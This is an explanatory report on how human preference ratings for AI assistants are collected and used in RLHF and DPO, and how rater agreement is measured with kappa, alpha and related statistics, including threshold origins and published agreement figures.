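# How reliable are human ratings of AI assistants' helpfulness? Rater agreement, kappa thresholds and the effects of rating noise

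## How helpfulness ratings are collected and used in training

Developers build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training a language model on large amounts of text and then tuning it to behave as an assistant. Part of the tuning uses human judgments, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the more helpful one. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits requests that have no answer key, such as those for a poem or an explanation, because people can often tell which of two responses is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

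In this report, raters are the people who judge an assistant's responses; many papers call them annotators or labelers. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. Raters often disagree about which response is better, and the effect of their disagreement depends partly on how the training procedure handles it.

### One prompt on the rater's screen

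Most companies keep their rating process private. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes data collection as one of the method's most opaque parts, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public releases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published one of these datasets in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, along with its rater guidelines, which include worked examples.

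In one example, the prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis and an explanation of how light intensity affects it and how plants have adapted. Response 1 is long, with a numbered list of the two stages, a bullet point each for low and high light, and a final paragraph on adaptations. Response 2 covers the same topics in three short paragraphs. Both are correct. The guidelines rate Response 1 "slightly better" for its style, formatting and some additional facts.

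Raters on this project first scored each response separately on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. They then compared the two responses, choosing one of six verdicts from "Response 1 is much better" (recorded as −3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and wrote a short justification. Wang and colleagues left out a tie (0) to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. A separate option, "Neither response is valid", covered pairs in which both responses fail badly, such as two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore.

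### Other rating formats

In the simplest format, raters must choose between responses A and B. Arena, a public website where visitors compare the responses of two models, also lets them choose a tie. On strength scales, raters also record how much better the winner is. A five-point version has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Lambert notes that even when raters record strength, developers often reduce it to a winner and a loser before training. In single-response formats, raters give one response a score from 1 to 5, or only a thumbs up or down.

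The rating format affects how disagreement appears in the data. Under forced choice, a rater who sees no difference between two responses must still pick one, and that guess is recorded in the same way as a firm preference. Single scores can hide a preference, since a rater may give both responses a 3 and still prefer one of them. Wang and colleagues found that raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Over the whole dataset, the two formats gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in scores.

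### The raters and their instructions

Professional raters produce most of the ratings used to train the best-known models, and developers buy this work from vendors such as Scale AI. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks. The buyer discards more of the early batches, he says, while the two sides settle the instructions. Ordinary users also contribute ratings, for instance when they choose the better of two responses in ChatGPT.

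The instructions given to raters can run to many pages, and few are public. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but later deleted them. Lambert links to a copy he recovered in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Raters should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact, and should prefer a response that challenges a false premise in the question. "Much better" fits when one response is correct and the other wrong. "Slightly better" applies only when the responses are equal on instructions and correctness, and their differences are minor or "a matter of personal preference".

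Such rules settle many cases, but not all. In the photosynthesis pair, they favour Response 1 for its formatting. But raters must also penalise unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter answer when the two are otherwise tied. A careful rater who found the extra detail superfluous could choose Response 2 without breaking any rule.

The number of raters per item varies. In the first HelpSteer dataset, one person scored each response. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Scale AI sent each pair to three to five people, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three verdicts closest together and rounded the result to a whole number. If the photosynthesis pair received −1, −1 and −2, the average of −1.33 would round to −1, and the pair would enter the training data with Response 1 as the winner. If it received −1, −1 and +1, the average would round to zero, and the pair would be excluded. Pairs that rounded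 to zero made up 22% of the samples. The team also removed the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest verdicts were more than two points apart. The remaining 7,118 pairs therefore contain much less disagreement than the raters expressed.

### From votes to scores

Developers use the surviving pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much raters would like the response. The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

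P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if 73% of raters prefer A, it is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Only differences between rewards affect the probability, so the rewards have no natural zero or unit. The best model that Wang and colleagues built gave rewards between about −33.5 and 2.7 on one benchmark, and none of those rewards can be interpreted without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

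Training minimises a penalty on each pair, −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model starts by giving both photosynthesis responses the same reward, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the model puts Response 1 ahead by 1, and rises to 1.31 if the model puts it behind by 1. If the pair received 73 votes out of 100 for Response 1, the total penalty would be lowest at a gap of about 1, because a wider gap would add more penalty on the 27 contrary votes than it removed on the other 73. In practice a pair usually comes up once, with one label, so the model has to pool the votes on many similar pairs.

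The formula treats a close vote as evidence that the responses are close in quality. If a hundred raters split evenly over the photosynthesis pair, the fitted gap is zero. That is correct if all hundred saw no difference and guessed. But the gap is also zero if fifty were students who badly wanted the detail and fifty were hurried readers who badly wanted the short version, even though none of them found the responses equal. Because the formula gives each response only one number, it cannot represent a response that is much better for some people and much worse for others.

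Strength ratings add information but do not remove this limit. Wang and colleagues multiplied the penalty by the recorded strength, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. A reward model trained directly on the single-response helpfulness scores reached 93.0. They concluded that the format matters little as long as the training makes full use of what the raters recorded.

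### Tuning the assistant

The assistant being tuned, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Wang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and compared each reward with the average of the other three. If four new answers about photosynthesis earned 2, 1, 0 and −1, the best would be 2 points above the average of the others and the worst 2 points below, so the update would favour the best and disfavour the worst. A penalty also keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. No rater sees these new answers, so the reward model's prediction replaces a human rating thousands of times. The procedure raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Arena Hard, a benchmark that another language model grades, from 55.7 to 85.0. The average response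 on a second benchmark also grew from about 1,730 characters to 2,200.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop with a single loss on preference pairs, as Lambert explains in his lecture on the method. It treats the policy's own probabilities as the reward. A response's implied reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy in training to its probability under the starting model. These implied rewards go into the same Bradley-Terry penalty. Training on the photosynthesis pair then makes Response 1 more probable relative to Response 2 than it was at the start. DPO is simpler to run, but in this basic form it learns only from the responses already in the dataset. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, three versions of DPO scored about 53 on Arena Hard.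 DPO also keeps the assumption that a split vote means a small gap between the responses.

### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always shows 73 kg for a 70 kg person is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but not valid, because they are wrong. If another scale shows 68, 72 and then 70 kg for the same person, its individual readings are less reliable, but their average is correct.

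Reliability is how consistently the same responses receive the same judgment, whether from different raters or from the same rater on another day. Researchers often summarise agreement between raters with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Validity is how well the judgments reflect helpfulness. If every rater picked the longer response, for example, the ratings would be perfectly reliable but would measure length instead of helpfulness.

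Lambert draws a similar distinction as a rule of thumb, saying that human preference data has more noise but less bias than preference data from AI models. In the same book, he also lists biases in human data, including a preference for longer responses and for ones that agree with the user.

### The place of human ratings in 2026

Developers now use three other kinds of feedback alongside human ratings. The closest substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges responses against written principles, was the earliest documented large-scale case. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer against a known solution, without a human or AI judge. For open-ended tasks,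 as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a reward. A rubric for the photosynthesis prompt might require the response to name both stages and at least one adaptation.

Developers still use human ratings to improve general chat quality, and NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models give the clearest public evidence. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an RLHF stage built on votes from Arena and on HelpSteer3, a later set of human preferences. The reward model is a language model that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a model trained mainly by RLHF to serve as a teacher of chat behaviour. Its training used newly collected preference data and rewards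 averaged over rubric items.

Rubrics can depend on human ratings too. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's choices between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. It then tested the rubrics against further human choices, and the best version matched about 66% of them. Noise in such choices would affect both the training and the test. The amount of human data used in the leading commercial models is not public. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preferences perform comparably to human ones, but that the leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

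### Four views of disagreement

Suppose two of three raters choose Response 1 of the photosynthesis pair and the third chooses Response 2. On the rater-error view, one response is more helpful and somebody missed it, perhaps through haste or by misreading a guideline. On the view that needs and tastes differ, all three may have judged correctly, each for the kind of reader they had in mind. A more sceptical view is that some of them had no settled preference and picked a response only because they had to. A fourth view is that a reward model trained on thousands of pairs will average out the odd vote, whatever its cause.

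## How agreement between raters is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two people judge the same 200 preference pairs and choose the same response in 170 of them, their percent agreement is 85%.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two raters who chose between two responses at random would match on about half of the pairs. Chance matches are rarer with more options, so raters who picked at random from the six verdicts of HelpSteer2-Preference would match about 17% of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that chance matches are also more frequent when one label is much more common than the others. If two raters each call a random 95% of responses "good", they match on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of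 90% would be slightly worse than chance. For this reason, *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of the field's statistics, calls reporting percent agreement alone "clearly inadequate".

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the raters' agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pe, is what two raters would reach if they chose independently of each other and of the responses, but used each label as often as they did in the data. Suppose the 200 preference pairs came out like this:

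| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The raters agreed on 170 of 200 pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Each rater chose A half the time, so by chance both would choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would choose B in another 25%. The agreement expected by chance (pe) is therefore 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the raters' agreement exceeded chance by 35 of a possible 50 percentage points.

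Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. When there are two labels and both raters use each one half the time, kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus 1, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50 and 90% gives 0.80.

A kappa from 200 pairs is an estimate with a margin of error. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012), a guide for health researchers, gives its standard error as the square root of po(1 − po) / (n(1 − pe)²), where n is the number of items. For the table above, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80. With 1,000 pairs and the same percentages, it would run from 0.66 to 0.74. Some papers instead report that their kappa differs significantly from zero, but this is a very weak result because it rules out only that the raters were labelling at random.

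The same calculation also measures test-retest agreement, where one person judges the same items twice. McHugh mentions a study of bone-density X-rays in which the coefficients for readers' consistency with themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

### When one label dominates

Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters mark 200 single responses as helpful or unhelpful, and each of them calls 90% helpful. They again agree on 170 of the 200:

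| | Rater 2: helpful | Rater 2: unhelpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: helpful | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Rater 1: unhelpful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17, although the percent agreement has not changed. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect.

Of the 20 responses that Rater 1 found unhelpful, Rater 2 agreed on only 5, or 25%. Rater 2 also labeled as unhelpful 15 of the 180 responses that Rater 1 found helpful, or 8%. Kappa is the difference between these two percentages, 0.17. Artstein and Poesio show that this holds for any two-label table in which one rater uses each label as often as the other does. They defend the low value by arguing that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that raters who call nearly everything helpful can agree very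 often without this ability.

*The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports extreme cases from health research. Eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they reached 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. On five others all the ratings were identical, and the researchers could not calculate kappa, because when raters use only one label, chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides by zero. McHugh trusts kappa less in such situations than Artstein and Poesio do. Its correction for chance assumes that raters guess on every item, which trained raters do not do, so she thinks it may lower the estimate of agreement too much. She advises researchers to report both percent agreement and kappa.

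In ratings of AI assistants, the prevalence effect is most likely with single-response scores. If a good assistant earns a 4 or 5 on most prompts, kappa depends heavily on the few poor responses. The same is true of labels for rare faults, such as dangerous advice.

Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the software puts the two responses in random order, because the better one is then on the left about half the time. But kappa still depends on how the analyst codes the verdicts. Suppose every pair sets a new model against an old one, and both raters prefer the new model in 90% of pairs. If they agree on 85% of pairs, kappa is 0.70 when the analyst codes each verdict as "left" or "right", but 0.17 when the same verdicts are coded as "new model" or "old model". The higher figure measures how well the raters agree on which response is better, and the lower one measures how well they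 agree on the exceptions where the old model won.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, to be steadier when one label dominates. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement, pe, differently. For two labels, pe is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items to which the raters give one of the labels. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on some items, and that very lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. AC1 is 0.70 in the balanced table, the same as kappa. In the lopsided table, pe is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives an AC1 of 0.82.

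AC1 suits an analyst who has other reasons to believe that the raters read every response, but it is a poor check on whether they did. If two raters independently call a random 95% of responses good, their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.90.

### Ordered scales

So far every disagreement has counted the same. On a five-point helpfulness scale, though, a 4 against a 5 is a small difference and a 1 against a 5 is a large one. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, takes account of this by averaging the size of the disagreements:

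κw = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between the two raters' scores for the same item, and De is the average disagreement expected by chance. In quadratic-weighted kappa, the size of a disagreement is the square of the gap in points, so a gap of 1 counts as 1, a gap of 2 as 4 and a gap of 4 as 16.

Take ten responses that two raters score from 1 to 5:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
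|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The raters match on four responses and differ by one point on six. Each rater gives every score twice, so chance agreement is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, and ordinary kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.25. The six one-point differences give an average squared difference of 0.6, while pairing the two raters' scores at random would give an average of 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85.

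Now suppose that the raters agree on everything except responses 2 and 9. Rater 1 gives response 2 a 1 and response 9 a 5, and Rater 2 does the reverse. Percent agreement doubles to 80% and ordinary kappa rises to 0.75, but the two four-point gaps raise the average squared gap to 3.2, and quadratic-weighted kappa falls to 0.20. If the scores will train a reward model, these two reversals probably do more harm than six one-point disagreements, and weighted kappa is the better measure.

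The analyst chooses the weights, and this choice can change the result a great deal. With linear weights, where a gap of 2 counts twice as much as a gap of 1, weighted kappa for the ratings in the table is 0.63. A paper that reports "kappa" for a five-point scale without naming the weights could be reporting 0.25, 0.63 or 0.85 for the same ten responses. Artstein and Poesio recommend weighted measures when some disagreements are worse than others, but warn that these measures make it even harder to judge whether a given value is good enough.

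### More than two raters

When three raters label each item, they can partly agree, so Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, compares their votes two at a time. If the votes on a preference pair are A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of votes matches, so the agreement for that item is 1/3. The average over all items replaces po. Chance agreement is calculated from each label's share of all raters' votes.

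Three raters with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 on balanced preference pairs still disagree on 22.5% of the pairs. Their average agreement is 85%, which means they vote unanimously on 77.5% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest.

Fleiss' kappa suits unordered categories and a fixed number of votes per item, which can come from different people for different items. In many rating projects the number of votes varies. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, has three to five per pair. Krippendorff's alpha can handle such data because it accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. Like weighted kappa, it has the form 1 − Do/De. The analyst chooses a measure of distance to suit the scale. For unordered labels every mismatch counts as 1, and for numerical scores the distance is the squared difference. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and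 Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure because of this generality. Its purpose, according to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), is to find out how far the data "can be trusted to represent something worthy of analysis".

Alpha and Fleiss' kappa also differ from Cohen's kappa in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own distribution of labels, while the other two pool all raters' labels. Suppose a strict rater gives every response exactly one point less than a lenient rater does, and the lenient rater's scores are spread evenly from 2 to 5. Their scores are perfectly correlated even though they never agree, so a correlation coefficient is a poor measure of agreement. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71. Alpha is lower, at 0.67 in a large sample, because it counts the whole difference in strictness as disagreement,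 whereas kappa treats some of it as expected by chance.

Artstein and Poesio prefer the pooled approach for judging a dataset, because the aim is to find out whether other raters with the same instructions would produce the same labels. They add that the difference from Cohen's kappa is usually small and shrinks as the number of raters grows. In one set of their data, two raters agreed on 70 of 100 sentences, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.348 and a pooled value of 0.341.

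How the raters worked matters more than this choice. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's rules as requiring at least three raters, selected by stated criteria, who work separately from instructions fixed in advance. Raters who discuss the hard cases will agree more often, but their agreement no longer shows that people working separately from the same instructions would choose the same labels. Agreement figures from a vendor's first batches are also a poor guide to later batches, because the vendor and client are still settling the instructions.

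### Easy and hard items

For numerical scores, these coefficients have another reading, in terms of variance. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as an analogue of the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability for numerical readings. Artstein and Poesio derive alpha as 1 minus the variance within items divided by the total variance. Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves in nearly the same way when raters use the scale alike:

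κw ≈ variance between items / (variance between items + variance of rater error)

The ten responses above can be used to check this. The total variance of their scores is 2. The error variance is half the average squared gap between the raters, or 0.3. That leaves 1.7 for real differences between the responses, and 1.7/2 is 0.85, which matches the value found earlier.

Kappa can change with the items being rated, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose that on the scale from −3 to +3, raters' verdicts on each pair of responses vary around the typical verdict with a variance of 1. In a pool of clear contrasts, where half the typical verdicts are −2 and half are +2, the variance between items is 4 and the reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. In a pool of close calls, where half are −1 and half are +1, the variance between items is 1 and the reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. The real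 scale has ends and no zero, so actual figures would differ somewhat, but reliability would still be lower for the close calls.

Choices between A and B show the same effect more directly, because people make fewer mistakes on easy pairs. If two raters agree on 95% of clear contrasts and 60% of near-ties, their kappas are 0.90 and 0.20, and a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of pair gives 0.55. A team that compares a strong model with a weak one will therefore tend to report higher agreement than a team that compares two versions of the same model. Removing contested pairs from a dataset raises kappa for the same reason.

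The variance between items also includes the effect of any preference the raters share, whether or not it relates to helpfulness. If they all give long responses an extra point, the scores of long and short responses differ more, and the coefficient can go up.

### One rater or the average of several

The coefficients so far describe the reliability of a single rater's label. An average over several raters is more reliable, because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance between items alone. If the reliability of one rater is r, the reliability of the average is

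R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.50, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of four reaches 0.80. With r at 0.70, three raters reach 0.88. These figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that raters' errors are independent, so averaging more raters does not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for longer responses.

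A paper may report the reliability of a single rater or that of several raters' average. Artstein and Poesio describe the usual practice in building a dataset, where several people label a small sample to measure agreement and one person labels each of the remaining items. The single-rater figure then applies to the bulk of the data, even if the paper reports the higher figure for the averaged sample. The higher figure applies when every item gets several votes and the developer keeps only their average. Majority voting on A-or-B labels brings a similar gain in reliability.

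### From kappa to a share of wrong labels

A developer may care less about kappa than about how many labels are wrong. Agreement alone cannot reveal that, but with some assumptions it gives an estimate. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, and each rater independently gives the reverse of it with probability e, the flip rate. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

po = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

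If A and B are correct equally often, and errors are equally likely in both directions, then pe is 0.5 and

κ = (po − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

Solving for the flip rate gives e = (1 − √κ) / 2. For a kappa of 0.70, √κ is 0.837 and e is about 8%. In 1,000 pairs, both raters would be right on about 843 and both wrong on 7, and they would disagree on the remaining 150. Each rater would be wrong on about 82 pairs, made up of the 7 shared mistakes and half of the 150 disagreements.

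| Percent agreement | Kappa | Flip rate if all pairs are equally hard | Flip rate if some pairs are certain and the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 25% | 37% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 27% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 20% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 8% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 10% |

The last column drops the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose the raters always get 70% of the pairs right and toss a coin on the other 30%. They disagree on half of the coin tosses, which is 15% of all pairs, so agreement is 85% and kappa is again 0.70. But each rater is now wrong on 15% of the pairs, nearly twice as many as before. When the flip rate varies from pair to pair, kappa equals (1 − 2ē)² + 4 × Var(e), where ē is the average flip rate and Var(e) its variance. The simple conversion therefore underestimates the average flip rate whenever there is any variation. As long as the raters'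 errors are independent and raters do no worse than chance on any pair, the true average flip rate lies between the values in the two columns.

Raters can also have different error rates. If one flips 2% of labels and the other 14%, kappa is (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.28) = 0.69. Two raters who each flip 8% would get almost the same kappa, so a reader cannot tell from kappa alone that one rater is careless.

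Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a harmful way. If both raters always choose the longer response, the conversion gives a flip rate of zero, even if the longer response is less helpful in 30% of the pairs. The conversion also assumes that every pair has a correct answer, which is not true under some views of disagreement.

McHugh converts agreement differently, reading 80% agreement as meaning that 20% of the data are wrong, since only one of two raters can be right when they disagree. But one of the two labels is right on each such item, and her figure matches the table only in the case of certainty mixed with guessing. Under the assumptions used here, kappa is already the square of the correlation between one rater's labels and the correct ones, which is 1 − 2e. McHugh squares kappa again, by analogy with a squared correlation, and treats the result as the share of the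 data that is reliable. This makes the data look much worse than they are. She would count only 49% of the data as reliable at a kappa of 0.70, but with independent errors between 85% and 92% of the labels are correct.

### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a kappa as "substantial" or "acceptable" and cite a source for the label. The most familiar labels come from Landis and Koch, whose paper on methods for analysing agreement used a single medical example throughout. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas were about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch assigned a label to each range of kappa to keep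 their wording consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They gave no evidence that reaching a given range makes data fit for a particular use. The scale is now used well beyond that example, and McHugh credits it to Cohen instead.

A stricter rule comes from content analysis, where researchers sort texts such as news reports into categories and then look for relationships between them. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff suggested 0.80 for good reliability and allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67. According to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), he based the rule on his observation that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended not to reach statistical significance when reliability was below 0.80. The rule assumes that disagreement is random noise, because patterned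 disagreement can create a relationship that is not there. Carletta introduced the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. She and Reidsma later wrote that researchers in the field came to treat 0.80 as a guarantee of quality and rarely followed the advice to look for patterns in the disagreement. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff had originally called the 0.67 line "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he thought even 0.80 was "a pretty low standard".

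Artstein and Poesio write that deciding what level of agreement is adequate is "little more than a black art". They chose 0.80 as the best single threshold because, in their experience of labelling text, only annotations above that level were of reasonable quality. But they doubt that one cut-off suits all purposes, since other researchers had built useful datasets with reliability of only about 0.70. They would rather see a paper report how many raters there were, whether they worked independently, and the full table of who chose what, so that readers can find disagreements that don't show in an overall figure.

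McHugh, concerned about patients, objected that the Landis and Koch scale could make a kappa of 0.41 seem acceptable, when a laboratory with so many wrong readings would be dangerous. She considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. Her concern is reasonable, but her figures for the share of faulty data are based partly on squared kappa, so they are weak support for her exact cutoffs.

| Source | Intended use | Cut-offs | A kappa of 0.70 |
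|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Discussing one diagnostic example | 0.21 fair, 0.41 moderate, 0.61 substantial, 0.81 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Krippendorff's 1980 textbook (for alpha) | Finding relationships in labelled texts | 0.67 tentative conclusions, 0.80 good | Tentative conclusions only |
| Artstein and Poesio | Building language datasets | 0.80, if there must be a threshold | Too low in their own work, enough for some datasets |
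| McHugh | Health research | 0.40 weak, 0.60 moderate, 0.80 strong, above 0.90 almost perfect | Moderate |

None of these texts sets a threshold at 0.70. They describe that value differently because their scales were meant for different uses and, in part, because their wording differs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, sensibly states that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Preference pairs are used to train a reward model, and none of the four scales was designed for that purpose.

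## How much raters agree about helpfulness

Two people comparing the same pairs of AI responses usually agree on which is better in 63% to 81% of pairs, while choosing at random would give 50%. Doctors and other professionals do not clearly agree more often. Published agreement values range more widely, from 0.37 to 0.996, partly because some tasks are easier and partly because researchers use different statistics and count ties differently.

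### The studies behind the first assistants

OpenAI's early experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had freelance workers pick the best of several summaries. A worker and a researcher chose the same one only 38% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) cut the choice to two summaries and managed their raters more closely. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, and the team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The raters then agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The researchers, who had written the instructions, were no more consistent. On one subset, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the raters 77% of the time.

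For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, across a much wider range of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first tested how well applicants recognised harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers also favoured applicants whose labels matched their own. The raters who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the screening raised agreement.

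For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic chose crowd workers mainly for the quality of their dialogues and let them decide what counted as helpful. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers called this agreement poor but suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on these comparisons than on the full test set. That test set included pairs from a separate exercise in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses, so the 63% probably does not reflect agreement about helpfulness alone.

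Three studies used other measures. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023) had three raters compare Llama 2 with rival models on about 4,000 prompts, using a seven-point scale. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models, on AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to the 80 questions of the MT-Bench test. They agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons with ties included and 81% with ties left out. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune at Google (2023) found a mean kappa of 0.59 among six trained raters who picked the best of five summaries.

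### Experts and recent figures

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with a human expert's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.8% agreement between graders, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other picks a winner. Haste is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because each comparison took over an hour on average.

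For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, physicians mark whether a response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, so strictness or leniency was not the main cause of disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, which the analysis could not separate because no physician marked the same case twice.

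Other expert studies give both higher and lower figures. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts who marked criteria for professional questions reached a kappa of 0.589 over 101 tasks. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two language technology researchers ranked AI-written research proposals on ten topics they knew. They agreed on 44% of pairs. On 46%, one saw a tie and the other chose a winner, and on the remaining 10% they chose opposite winners.

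Raters agree even less on scores for single responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found a weighted kappa of 0.48 among trained students in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for one rater's score of AI interpretations of text in qualitative research.

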